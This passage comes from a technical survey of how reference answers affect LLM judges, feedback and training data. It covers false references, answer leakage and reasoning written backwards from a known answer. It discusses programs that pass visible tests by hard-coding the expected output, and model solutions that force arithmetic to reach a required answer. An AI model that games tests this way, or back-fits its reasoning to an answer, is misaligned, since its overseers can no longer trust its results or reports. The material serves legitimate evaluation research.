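The type of question also matters. A model can recall Shere Khan at once, but it has to work out the force on the bottom of a swimming pool, and the physics markers had to give a mark without showing any working. A force ten times too large can still look plausible, while Bing Russell is an obviously wrong answer to a question about *The Jungle Book*. Plausible false references, which are closer to the altered physics solutions, generally caused smaller losses than random ones. The swap experiment on very hard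 physics also fits an effect of question type, since models usually passed a faulty solution if a false answer matched it.

A worked solution also gives a model more to compare than a single name does, and even a correct solution can make its marking too rigid. Without a solution, nine physics answers that deserved full marks got zero from all five models. With the correct solution, 12 did. Yeadon and colleagues think the models may have treated the solution as a stricter template and rejected valid answers that were worded differently. The solution still helped, because the number of worthless answers that got full marks from all five models fell from 13 to 2.

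### When the judge writes its own reference

A judge without a reference can answer the question itself and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this method with 11 models. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, the method worked better than ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions correctly.

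Using a judge's own answer as the reference makes its verdicts depend more on whether it can solve the problem. Without that reference, answering a question correctly was only weakly related to judging other models' answers to it correctly. The correlation, adjusted for whether the judged answer was right, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of model and test. With the reference, it was above 0.5 in 22 of the 33.

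Lin and colleagues warn that such a judge may penalise a right answer because its own answer is wrong. On the tank problem, a judge that adds the leak to the inflow gets 12 minutes, so it would reject the correct answer of 20 and pass the faulty candidate solution. A judge that compares answers perfectly but gets 30% of questions wrong will reject every right answer to those questions. It is unlikely to detect its mistake, because nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

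### How often real references are wrong

Researchers planted the false references in these experiments, but real references are often wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* and found 16 defective reference answers. They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required choosing a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard.

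*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* gives a higher figure for the same source, Humanity's Last Exam, using a broader definition of a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt at 98 of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. Experts blamed the question or reference in 86 of these cases, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in 8. At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore faulty, although many of the faults may be unclear wording or missing assumptions rather than wrong answers. The judgements are also uncertain, since across the four benchmarks reviewed this way, two reviewers of the same question agreed on the cause only 71% of the time.

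The same audit checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, an expert-written test of condensed matter theory, and found faults in 30. Faults seem far less common in more ordinary tests. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of 14 Arabic benchmarks that removed at most 3.1% of the questions from any benchmark. The paper's own audit removed 199 of 7,017 questions (2.8%) from a mathematics benchmark, but checked only those that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. Errors can also spread to new benchmarks because developers often copy questions and answers from older ones, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out.

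Some wrong references are easy to catch. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the θs are angles between stars, and its reference answer is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and their ratio can't be either. A model could therefore report the error without solving the problem. The correct value is 2 − √2. The question's author had the right expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

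### Follow, override or report

Suppose a reference is wrong with probability e, a model's own answer is wrong with probability m, and the two errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that the reference is the wrong one is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + m(1 − e)].

This probability is above one half exactly when e is greater than m. With e at 3% and m at 5%, it is 37%, so the model should usually treat its own answer as the wrong one. Raising e to 16% raises the probability to 78%. But if e stays at 16% and the model gets 35% of the questions wrong, as the three models that wrote the hard physics solutions did, the probability falls to 26%. Neither rate is usually known for a particular question, which is a good reason for the model to report a conflict instead of settling it silently.

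Whether a model should follow a reference it thinks is wrong depends on the task. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that agree with a reference, as *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes. A model whose job is to measure that agreement should follow the reference and flag its doubts separately. Otherwise its own mistakes affect the rewards, and the developers can't tell which references need fixing. Following the reference also makes sense when it may contain newer facts than the model's training data.

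A different standard applies when a model corrects a pupil's work, because the pupil needs a true explanation. If the teacher's reference answer to the tank problem is 15 minutes, the model should still subtract the leak and give 20. It should also tell the teacher that 15 conflicts with its working and seems to ignore the leak. Silently overriding the reference would leave the teacher using a wrong answer key for the rest of the class. Reporting the conflict also helps if the model is wrong, because the teacher can check the subtraction.

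For open-ended factual questions, *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* recommends trusting answers that match the reference but checking those that don't against independent facts. It examined 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but that didn't match the references. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780. This recommendation works well when references are incomplete but is less safe when they are false, because a wrong answer can match a false reference and go unchecked.

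Instructions often don't make clear whether a model should follow the reference or judge correctness for itself. A grading prompt in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) calls the reference the ground truth and asks whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". Under a literal reading, no answer can pass when the reference is false, because any answer equivalent to it is also false. GPT-4o's verdicts on SciQ came close to this. The models marking physics could return only a number, so they couldn't report a false solution even if they noticed it.

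When models' answers conflict with the reference, checking the conflict can reveal errors in the reference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared statistics exam keys with the answers of several models and manually reviewed every question where at most one model matched the key. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used the answer patterns of 114 models to find suspect labels, and 95% of the 200 labels it ranked most suspect were wrong. Such comparisons work only if the models answer without seeing the reference. The five physics markers all gave zero to the same correct answers because they had seen the same false solution.

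## How does the answer leak into tests that are meant to withhold it?

Even when a prompt omits the reference answer, information about the answer can reach the model through other text in the prompt or through its training. The table lists five channels for this leakage, using the tank problem as the example.

| Channel | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from a writer who knows the answer | "Your last line should come to 20." | Mask the answer, or use a writer who doesn't know it |
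| Task text or error messages | "A good solution subtracts the leak." | Scan every field the model can see |
| Intermediate results | "The tank gains 6 litres a minute." | Mask these too, or score only what the text didn't disclose |
| Software tests | "Inputs 120, 8, 2: expected output 20." | Grade on hidden tests with other inputs |
| Training data | The model has already seen this problem with its answer | Use new problems or new numbers |

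### Feedback from a writer who knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction*, one model solves problems and another writes feedback on its wrong answers. The feedback writer sees the question, all the solver's attempts, the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. It is told to explain which step was wrong or how to reach the answer, without revealing it. The solver sees only the feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The solvers were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old, and the main feedback writer was GPT-4.1 mini.

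Writers sometimes disclose the answer despite such instructions, so a program searches the feedback for it and puts "[masked]" in its place. What the program looks for depends on the task:

- In multiple-choice questions, it masks the letter of the correct option in every format, such as "(A)".
- In trivia questions, it masks every accepted form of the answer, including alternative names.
- In mathematics, it masks the final number where it stands alone or in the box that marks a final answer.
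- In five-digit multiplication, it also masks the partial products.

The last rule is needed because a solver that received the partial products would only have to add them. To multiply 19,365 by 12,534, for instance, one can multiply 19,365 by 10,000, 2,000, 500, 30 and 4 and add the results.

The feedback helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick finished at 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 percentage points (eight of the 30 problems) higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it finished at 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. But every solver levelled off below its target, the score of an ideal solver that used all the feedback. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points below target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model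 passed 20% on multiplication using the rules of base 16.

Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the Claude models never solved. It attributed all the AIME failures and 63% to 65% of the MMLU Pro failures to the solver not following good feedback. It attributed most of the rest to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

The shortfall measures a failure to use feedback only if the masking removes the answer and nothing else. If the masking misses some answers, the solver can copy them, which raises its score and makes the shortfall look too small. The finding that solvers fall short would still hold, but the 26.7-point gain would no longer measure how well they use explanations. The classification can't detect successful copying because it covers only unsolved problems.

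Feedback with too little information causes the opposite error, since the solver may fail because it wasn't told enough. In one printed example of a solver resisting feedback, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and Llama 4 Scout chose wheat. The feedback attributed the revolution to "a specific cereal" without naming it and advised reviewing the historical timeline. The solver chose wheat again, but it had learned little except that wheat was wrong. For a factual question like this, any useful hint may give away the answer.

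The masking rules also leave gaps. If the feedback names three of four options and the program masks the fourth, the solver can work out the missing letter. In the mathematics tasks other than multiplication, the program is designed to keep intermediate steps, so on the tank problem it would allow "divide 120 by 6 to get [masked]".

A reviewer that hasn't seen the reference answer can't leak it. In *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B reviewed mathematics solutions by the smaller Qwen3-4B without seeing the reference answer. The reviewer first checked the work in private, then told the solver which step failed first and why. It was instructed not to state or hint at an answer of its own. With ordinary prompting, the solver's score on AIME 2025 rose from 41.4% in the first round to 70.3% in the fifth.

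The reviewer may still have passed on parts of its own solution, but it could also do that for problems whose answers nobody knows. When the reviewer had judged a final answer wrong, the solver still gave the same answer in the next round 44.3% of the time. Masking can't explain those repetitions, because the experiment didn't use it.

### Edits that do part of the work

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also used a critic that knows the answer. The critic, GPT-5-mini, describes the earliest critical error and suggests a fix, and a further step removes any disclosure of the final answer. In the standard version, the solver receives this critique as a message and rewrites its solution. In the in-place version, an editor, also GPT-5-mini, uses the critique to correct the faulty sentence inside the solution, then deletes any later text that may depend on the error. The solver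 continues from there.

Masking hides the right answer and pruning removes wrong reasoning that the solver might otherwise repeat, but neither stops the editor from solving the hard part of the problem. On the tank problem, the editor would change step 1 to 8 − 2 = 6 and delete step 2, leaving the solver to divide 120 by 6.

On a set of hard competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 55.0% to 92.8% after nine rounds of edits and to 86.2% after nine of messages. On GPQA without answer options, it rose from 10.3% to 69.1% with edits and to 46.0% with messages. These gains combine the solver's ability with the editor's, so Choi and colleagues also tested the solver when it received the edited solution as a message, along with the whole earlier conversation. It then reached 85.8% on the competition problems and 61.1% on GPQA. The remaining lead of 7 or 8 points for direct editing probably doesn't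 come from extra information in the edits, since the same editor wrote them in both versions.

The editor was unreliable. In a check on the competition problems with another solver, Gemma-3-4B, the editor made an appropriate edit only 40.6% of the time. It often repaired the error incompletely or left text that depended on the error. Choi and colleagues suggest that a human expert would produce larger gains, which is plausible, but a better editor would also do more of the solver's work.

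The logic puzzles used by Choi and colleagues offer a way to deal with feedback that discloses part of the answer. Each puzzle is a grid in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in each house and what they drink. The feedback gives up to four correct entries per round, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Choi and colleagues separately measured the share of wrong entries not mentioned in the feedback that were right in the next round, which the solver couldn't have copied. This share eventually fell below 10% with ordinary messages and was higher throughout with direct edits.

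### A control group that already had the fix

Leaks can also spoil a comparison by helping the control group. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents submit recipes to a program that rejects any that break its rules, such as French recipes with coconut milk. The agent gets one of three replies: a generic error, a plain-English diagnosis, or the diagnosis plus a structured suggestion that contains the fix. In an early version, agents did about equally well with the plain-English and structured replies.

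An audit found two leaks. The plain-English messages were supposed to contain only the diagnosis, but they also named the fix, such as the required brand of flour or the exact amount. When Canedo and Chethan removed those details, the gap still didn't widen as expected. The second leak was in each prompt's task text, which included the experimenter's notes on what would count as success, such as "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". Agents in all three conditions saw these notes.

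Canedo and Chethan then wrote a script to catch such leaks before a test runs. It collects the known fixes from the tables in the rule-checking program and adds a hand-picked list of giveaways, such as "11 eggs" or the scaling ratio 1.625. It searches every task field the model can see and reports a failure if it finds a match. The table gives the percentages of successful attempts after the audit, each based on 30 attempts.

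| Model | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and structured fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Canedo and Chethan conclude that structure beats verbosity, but the audited comparison doesn't isolate structure. Only the structured reply now contains the fix, so the last two columns differ in information as well as format. The early version, in which both replies contained the fix, was closer to a test of format. It showed little difference, though the leaked notes may have hidden one. A fourth condition that stated the fix in plain English would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the fix.

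The script finds only the strings on its list. The message "coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine" passes, although it greatly narrows the choice of fix. Canedo and Chethan accept this because an honest error message has to identify what is wrong. Both leaks were discovered because the results looked wrong. A leak that produced the expected result might have gone unnoticed, which is another reason to scan before every run.

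### Hints that imply the answer

A model can look for leaks that a list of strings would miss. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for a 32-billion-parameter model. The hint writer never sees the answer, but it is rewarded during training when the larger model succeeds, so it could learn to solve the problem itself and pass on the result.

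Labiad and colleagues checked for leaks by giving a judge model the correct answer and one hint at a time, and asking whether the hint contained the answer or an equivalent value. The judge flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. The team used a judge instead of a text search because a short answer, such as 2, can easily appear in a hint for unrelated reasons.

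The judge's instructions allow hints that nearly give away the answer. They tell the judge not to solve the problem and to pass hints that give only methods, reformulations or "partial setups". It should therefore pass "divide 120 by the difference between 8 and 2", which leaves only arithmetic.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem. The question asks for a generating function, a polynomial whose coefficients count the ways to share balls among five jugglers with at most seven each. It then asks for the number of ways to share 25 balls. A hint from the trained model gives the polynomial for one juggler, 1 + x + … + x⁷, and includes the instruction to raise it to the fifth power. This fully answers the first part of the question, but the recorded answer is only the final number, 926, so the judge has no reason to flag the hint.

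Labiad and colleagues say that leakage can't explain their gains. This is convincing for hints that state the answer, because flagged hints affected only 3% of problems, while hints raised the share of problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%. It is less convincing for hints that imply the answer. Only 2.2% of attempts with hints succeeded, so few hints can have made the answer obvious. But each problem came with about ten hints, so even if only 2% of hints made the answer obvious, they could affect up to a fifth of the problems, which is about the size of the gain.

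In another control, the larger model received hints written for a different problem, and its score fell to 23.9%. This shows that the content of the hints matters, but the score would fall whether the original hints contained good ideas or disguised answers. A more direct check would be to show a model the hint without the question. If it can still produce 20 from "divide 120 by the difference between 8 and 2", the hint effectively contains the answer.

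Sometimes the question itself implies the answer. In *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), models write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe things like heat flow. The model receives only the task specification, while the evaluator keeps the reference solutions and the settings that produced them. For some tasks, the researchers start with a formula for the solution and derive the equation from it. They have to give the model that equation even though they withhold the formula.

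When a test equation is built from a chosen solution, it can give that solution away. For example, starting from u = sin(πx) gives −u″ = π² sin(πx), with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and anyone who knows some calculus can guess u from the right-hand side. A program that returned the guessed formula would be accurate without solving anything numerically. No scan could remove this clue, because the right-hand side is part of the question.

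### Visible and hidden tests

Software tests usually pair inputs with expected outputs, so showing a model a test also shows it an answer. Suppose a program must calculate the filling time of any tank, and the visible test has a volume of 120, an inflow of 8, an outflow of 2 and an expected output of 20. A program that always returns 20 passes. So does one with a wrong formula chosen to produce 20, which adds the two rates, divides the volume by the sum, and then adds the inflow (120 / 10 + 8 = 20). Both fail a hidden test with inputs 180, 9 and 3, where the correct output is 30 but they return 20 and 24.

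Hidden tests therefore serve as a withheld answer, but they have to vary. A program that divides every volume by 6 passes both of these tests, because the tank gains 6 litres a minute in each. It would fail a test with inputs 200, 7 and 2.

In the programming experiments by Block and colleagues, the feedback shows the first visible test that a program fails, with the input, the program's output and the expected output. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests, visible and hidden. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, a typical problem has three visible tests and 40 hidden ones. The visible tests catch only about 60% of wrong programs.

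Qwen3-4B's first attempts were correct 34.1% of the time. If 40% of its wrong programs also passed the public tests, it would score about 60% on those tests but only 34% on the full set. Such a gap wouldn't prove that the model copied expected outputs, because a few small tests also miss ordinary mistakes. Copying would make the gap grow as the model received more feedback, so researchers should report both scores before and after feedback.

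Block and colleagues made half of the private tests visible as well, and the feedback then caught more than 90% of wrong programs. This change also disclosed more of the answers used to grade the programs. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment measures how well a model uses informative feedback, not how well its programs handle unseen tests. The other half of the private tests stayed hidden, so a program that only reproduced the visible outputs would still fail.

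### Answers the model already knows

If a model memorised the answer in training, filtering the prompt cannot remove it. The model still has the answer in the answer-blind condition, so comparing that condition with an answer-aware one will understate how much the model relies on known answers.

In Mang and colleagues' study of "miracle steps" in competition-style mathematics, a small model's 64 best guesses included the right answer 20 percentage points more often for problems with miracle steps than for the others. This difference is better evidence of memory than either group's rate alone, because it links answers the model could guess to problems where the written derivation broke down. Either rate alone is harder to interpret, because a list of 64 guesses can contain a small whole number by luck and a model can solve some easy problems without writing anything down.

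One way to control for leakage is to test a model on problems published after its training. LiveCodeBench makes this possible by regularly adding new contest problems. Block and colleagues used 131 problems from February to April 2025, but a model trained in 2026 would have to be tested on newer ones.

Researchers can also generate problems. The multiplication task in *Feedback Friction* uses 450 of the roughly eight billion possible pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model is unlikely to have memorised many of the products. Changing the numbers in a familiar problem also makes a memorised answer wrong, as "20 minutes" is for the 180-litre tank, though a model that remembers the method can still solve it.

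## How can text written towards a known answer be recognised, and what does it teach?

To tell whether a finished solution was written towards a known answer, a reader can look for steps that don't follow or measure how much the answer influenced the wording. Changing the numbers in the problem doesn't help with a solution that is already written. Researchers have also trained models on text written towards a known answer to see what the models learn.

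Developers often produce text written towards a known answer on purpose. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the practice in *STaR* (2022). Their model tries to solve problems step by step. When it gets one wrong, it is given the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads there. It then trains on both its successful solutions and this reasoning, and the cycle repeats. This improved its results, but the paper does not settle how to filter out bad reasoning on questions that a model often gets right by chance, such as those with only two possible answers.

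### Steps that force the result

The clearest sign that text was written towards a known answer is a late step justified only by producing that answer, like the unexplained subtraction in the spoons problem. Ikram and colleagues give another example, in which Melanie sells a third of her vacuum cleaners at one house, two more at the next and half of the rest at a third house, and has 5 left. Claude Sonnet 4 worked backwards to find that she had 12 after the first house, and correctly calculated that she started with 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18. The prompt required 36, so the model wrote that 18 was not right and that she started with 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. That is the same calculation in a different order, and it also equals 18.

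The prompt told the model to commit to one plausible mistake from the first sentence, to keep its arithmetic correct and to avoid words such as "wait". This solution broke all three rules.

Ikram and colleagues call a second pattern "incoherent-forced", in which the solution contains incorrect arithmetic, circular logic or unexplained numbers. They had another model, gpt-oss-120B, rate how closely 26,584 generated solutions resembled a typical pupil's mistake, and told it to give the lowest score to solutions showing either pattern. It gave 23.8% of the solutions the lowest score, but other unrealistic solutions also get that score, so this isn't exactly the rate of forced endings.

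The judge missed some forced endings too. One solution that passed every filter concerns a driver who has to cover the last 90 miles in an hour. It correctly finds that he needs to drive at 90 miles per hour, but then concludes that he should average 60 because he has already driven at 60.

Another filter hides the last line of each solution and has a small model continue from what is left. The researchers trained this model to follow a student's reasoning without correcting it. It reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of the solutions, but it is imperfect, reaching the recorded answer for 70.2% of the student solutions in its test set. The filter can also miss forced endings, which it isn't designed to catch, because the small model can follow an unjustified step to the target if that step comes before the hidden line.

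Forced steps are easy to see in these examples because the supplied answer was wrong, so no valid argument could reach it. When the supplied answer is right, a model that can solve the problem may just write a valid solution, so a lack of forced steps doesn't show that the writer didn't already know the answer. Some models force the ending even then, as Qwen2.5-72B-Math did in the problem about James's and Matt's ages.

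A different sign can appear in critiques, when they approve every step and then suddenly reject the final answer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in some critiques that Qwen2.5-72B wrote with a correct solution in its prompt. For the tank problem, such a critique would accept 8 + 2 = 10 and 120 / 10 = 12, then call 12 wrong. If both steps were sound, 12 would be right, so the verdict must have come from something other than the steps.

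A critique that first objects at the last step can still be correct, because some solutions contain no earlier mistake, like that of the student who gave 5 as the number of kitchens on the whole space station. The reader therefore has to check whether the critique explains what is wrong with that step or only notes that the number should be different.

### Three measures of the answer's influence

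Some text written towards a known answer shows no sign of it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore propose three measures of "anchoring", which is how strongly reasoning depends on an answer its writer could see. In all three, Q is the question, A the answer and R the reasoning.

Lexical anchoring measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the reasoning:

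Σ w(x) · min(r(x), a(x)) / Σ w(x) · a(x)

Both sums are over the content words x that appear in the answer but not in the question. a(x) is the number of times x occurs in the answer, r(x) is the number of times it occurs in the reasoning, and w(x) is a weight that is larger for rarer words.

Suppose the answer to the tank problem is "20 minutes, at a net gain of 6 litres a minute". Removing common words and words from the question leaves 20, 6, "net" and "gain". If each number has weight 1 and each word has weight 2, the reasoning "8 − 2 = 6, and 120 / 6 = 20" scores (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 0.33, because it contains both numbers but neither word. The second 6 doesn't raise the score, because the formula takes the smaller of the two counts. A model that had never seen the answer could write the same line, so some overlap is normal.

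Trajectory anchoring measures how much more certain the model becomes about its next token when it can see the answer. The uncertainty is the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 0 bits when one token is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. For reasoning of n tokens, the measure is the average drop:

(1/n) Σ [H(next token given Q and R so far) − H(next token given Q, A and R so far)]

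For example, suppose "8 − 2 = 6" is five tokens and that, without the answer, the model is equally likely to write plus or minus after the 8. The entropy at that position is then 1 bit. If seeing the answer, 20, raises the probability of minus to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the answer changes nothing at the other four positions, the score is (1 − 0.47) / 5 = 0.11 bits.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the measure. First, the sign decides whether the solution is right, but it counts for only one-fifth of the average. In practice, Peng and colleagues estimate the average from just five points in each text, which could easily miss a decisive token. Second, if the model had been 90% sure of plus without the answer and 90% sure of minus with it, the entropy would be 0.47 bits both times, so the measure would show no influence even though the answer had reversed the choice.

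Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning. Let ℓ(A | C) = (1/m) log₂ P(A | C), where m is the number of tokens in the answer and P(A | C) is the probability that a model gives the answer after seeing context C. The score is

[ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

with negative results set to 0. Suppose the answer is the single token "20". If its probability is 1/16 from the question alone and 1/2 after the reasoning, the two logarithms are −4 and −1, and the score is (−1 + 4) / 4 = 0.75. The reasoning has removed three quarters of the uncertainty about the answer.

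Sound reasoning should also make the answer easy to predict. The correct "8 − 2 = 6, and 120 / 6 =" makes 20 nearly certain, and so does the back-fitted "12 + 8 =", so both score close to 1. Ikram and colleagues treat recoverability as a mark of quality, since a real misconception should lead a reader to the pupil's answer. A high score on a mathematics problem is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the text was written towards a known answer.

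The measure is more useful for the texts that Peng and colleagues studied. Their "answers" are whole replies to requests from users of a chat service, and many different replies could suit the same request. Reasoning written without access to the reply removed only 0.3% of the uncertainty about the reply. For reasoning written with access, the typical figure was between 5% and 6%.

### Telling a model to hide the answer

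Peng and colleagues compared four ways of prompting a model for reasoning when the answer is in the prompt. The first simply asks for reasoning that connects the question to the answer. The second tries an obvious remedy, telling the model to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end. The third is a stronger version of the second, with threats. In the fourth, the model first writes an abstract plan, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fills it in. The table gives rescaled scores, where 50 is roughly typical of the four methods and lower means less dependence on the answer.

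| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect question and answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly lowered the overlap in wording but raised the answer's influence on the choice of tokens. Peng and colleagues compare this to telling people not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid stating it. That explanation fits the result, but they didn't test it directly.

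The rise is also small compared with the effect of showing the answer. Before rescaling, the average drop in entropy was 0.02 for reasoning written without the answer, 0.32 with the answer, and 0.35 with both the answer and an instruction to hide it. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the rescaled trajectory score rose only from 49.6 to 50.8.

Another reason for caution is that an earlier version of the study seemed to show the same rise with a different entropy measure, but the rise nearly disappeared when Peng and colleagues recalibrated that measure against answer-blind reasoning. They dropped it because it depended too much on the length and format of the text. The new measure addresses the question much more directly by comparing the same text with and without the answer. A related measure that would detect a reversal from plus to minus also rose, from 0.96 to 1.00.

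The absence of answer words is weak evidence of independent reasoning. The trajectory measure is better evidence, but it requires the answer and a model whose token probabilities are available. It can therefore be used to audit training data, but not by a reader who has only the text.

### Training on solutions that aim at the answer

If writing towards an answer damages the reasoning, a model trained on that reasoning should do worse when it has no answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. The model wrote one set of solutions from the problems alone. For the other set, it also saw the correct answer and was asked to write reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers and used the same 935 problems for both sets.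 They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set and tested both copies on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, without showing them any answers.

The original model scored 95.2%. The copy trained on answer-blind solutions scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on the other set scored 78.9%. Both sets had passed the same check of the final answer, so that check can't detect whatever caused the drop.

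The loss was larger on harder problems. It was zero at the easiest of the five difficulty levels, 21 points at the fourth and 19 at the fifth. On 60 problems from the AIME competition, the two scores were 71.7% and 44.4%. Shorter solutions didn't cause the loss, since retraining on answer-blind solutions cut to the same length gave 95.0% on MATH-500.

Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. The researchers kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction.

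| What the model saw while writing the training solutions | MATH-500 after training (%) |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 95.1 |
| Answer, neutral instruction ("out-of-band") | 94.3 |
| Answer, neutral instruction ("final-check") | 93.7 |
| Answer, told to derive it first and reveal it at the end | 90.7 |
| Answer, asked for reasoning that arrives at it | 78.9 |

The request to arrive at the answer therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss. The two neutral versions used a slightly different training setup, in which one answer-blind run scored 96.2%, so seeing the answer may lower the score by closer to two points than one, but either figure is far less than 16.

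The fourth instruction in the table recovered most of the lost accuracy, although Peng and colleagues found a similar instruction unhelpful. One possible reason is that the fourth instruction explicitly asked for a derivation from scratch, but the training material also differed. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-aware reasoning, and reached only 35.0% with the instruction to hide the answer. The answer may not be responsible for most of that fall, because they trained on chat requests with little competition mathematics and their AIME comparison included no model trained on answer-blind reasoning.

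### The answer-first rate

Lee and colleagues looked for a sign that a simple program could count. They record where a solution first states the correct answer, as a fraction of its length, and call the solution "answer-first" if this is within the first fifth. The answer-first rate of a collection C is

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2],

where |C| is the number of solutions, pos(c) is the position of the first mention in solution c, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. A 500-word solution to the tank problem that first mentions 20 minutes at word 60 has a position of 0.12, so it is answer-first.

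The rate was 47.4% for solutions written towards the answer and 26.6% for answer-blind ones. Because the sign is also common in answer-blind solutions, it can't establish how a particular solution was written. On an easy problem, a model may find the answer quickly and spend the rest of the text checking it. A stricter cut-off separates the two sets better, because 41.9% of the solutions written towards the answer stated it in the first twentieth of the text, compared with 13.3% of the answer-blind ones.

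Solutions that stated the answer early made worse training data. Lee and colleagues divided the answer-aware solutions into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a copy on each group. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. The groups contain different problems, so the researchers also trained copies on answer-blind solutions to the same two sets of problems. These scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems explains very little of the gap.

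They then deleted the line that first stated the answer in each of the 438 solutions. This removed about 1.4% of a typical solution and raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

Lee and colleagues describe these solutions as justifying the answer backwards instead of deriving it. But deleting one line repaired much of the damage, which would be unlikely if the rest of the reasoning were mostly invented to fit the answer. The text after that line seems to have been a fairly good example of how to solve the problem, and the main harm seems to have come from learning to announce an answer before working it out.

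The trained model's behaviour on new problems fits this interpretation. With no answer in the prompt, the copy trained on answer-aware solutions still stated its own final answer early in 48.7% of its solutions, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind copy. It did so in 74.2% of its wrong solutions and 44.7% of its right ones. It also wrote longer solutions and more often failed to finish, giving no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind copy. If a model starts the 180-litre tank problem by stating that the answer is 20 minutes, the rest of its solution has to either justify that answer or change it.

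The change in the answer-first rate, measured before any training, also predicted the loss in accuracy. Across eight models, the more the rate rose when a model could see the answer, the more accuracy the model lost by training on the resulting text, with a correlation of 0.96. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no change in the rate and lost 1.2 points, while Qwen3-1.7B's rate rose by 26 points and it lost 30. The sample is small, and it excludes a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because training left both copies almost unable to finish a solution.

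Training on answer-aware solutions isn't always harmful. On two multiple-choice tests, there was no reliable difference between the copies. A weaker model can also gain from answer-aware solutions, though it would gain more from answer-blind ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 79.6% to 82.4% after training on answer-aware solutions, and to 89.7% after training on answer-blind ones.

This may explain how STaR could improve its model. Lee and colleagues imitated its method by adding explanations of the known answer only for problems that the model had failed to solve. The same DeepSeek model then scored 90.7%, well above its starting score but below the 92.2% it reached using only solutions it had written without seeing the answer. The added explanations lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2% to 91.2%, though that model had little left to gain.

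### Critiques that use a reference solution

Tang and colleagues found the opposite effect when they trained a model to criticise solutions instead of writing them. Their method, called SCRIT, has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-72B receives a problem, a candidate solution and another solution that reaches the correct answer. It first describes the ideas and likely pitfalls in the correct solution.
2. It examines the candidate's steps in order, stops at the first error, and writes a correction that keeps the earlier steps.
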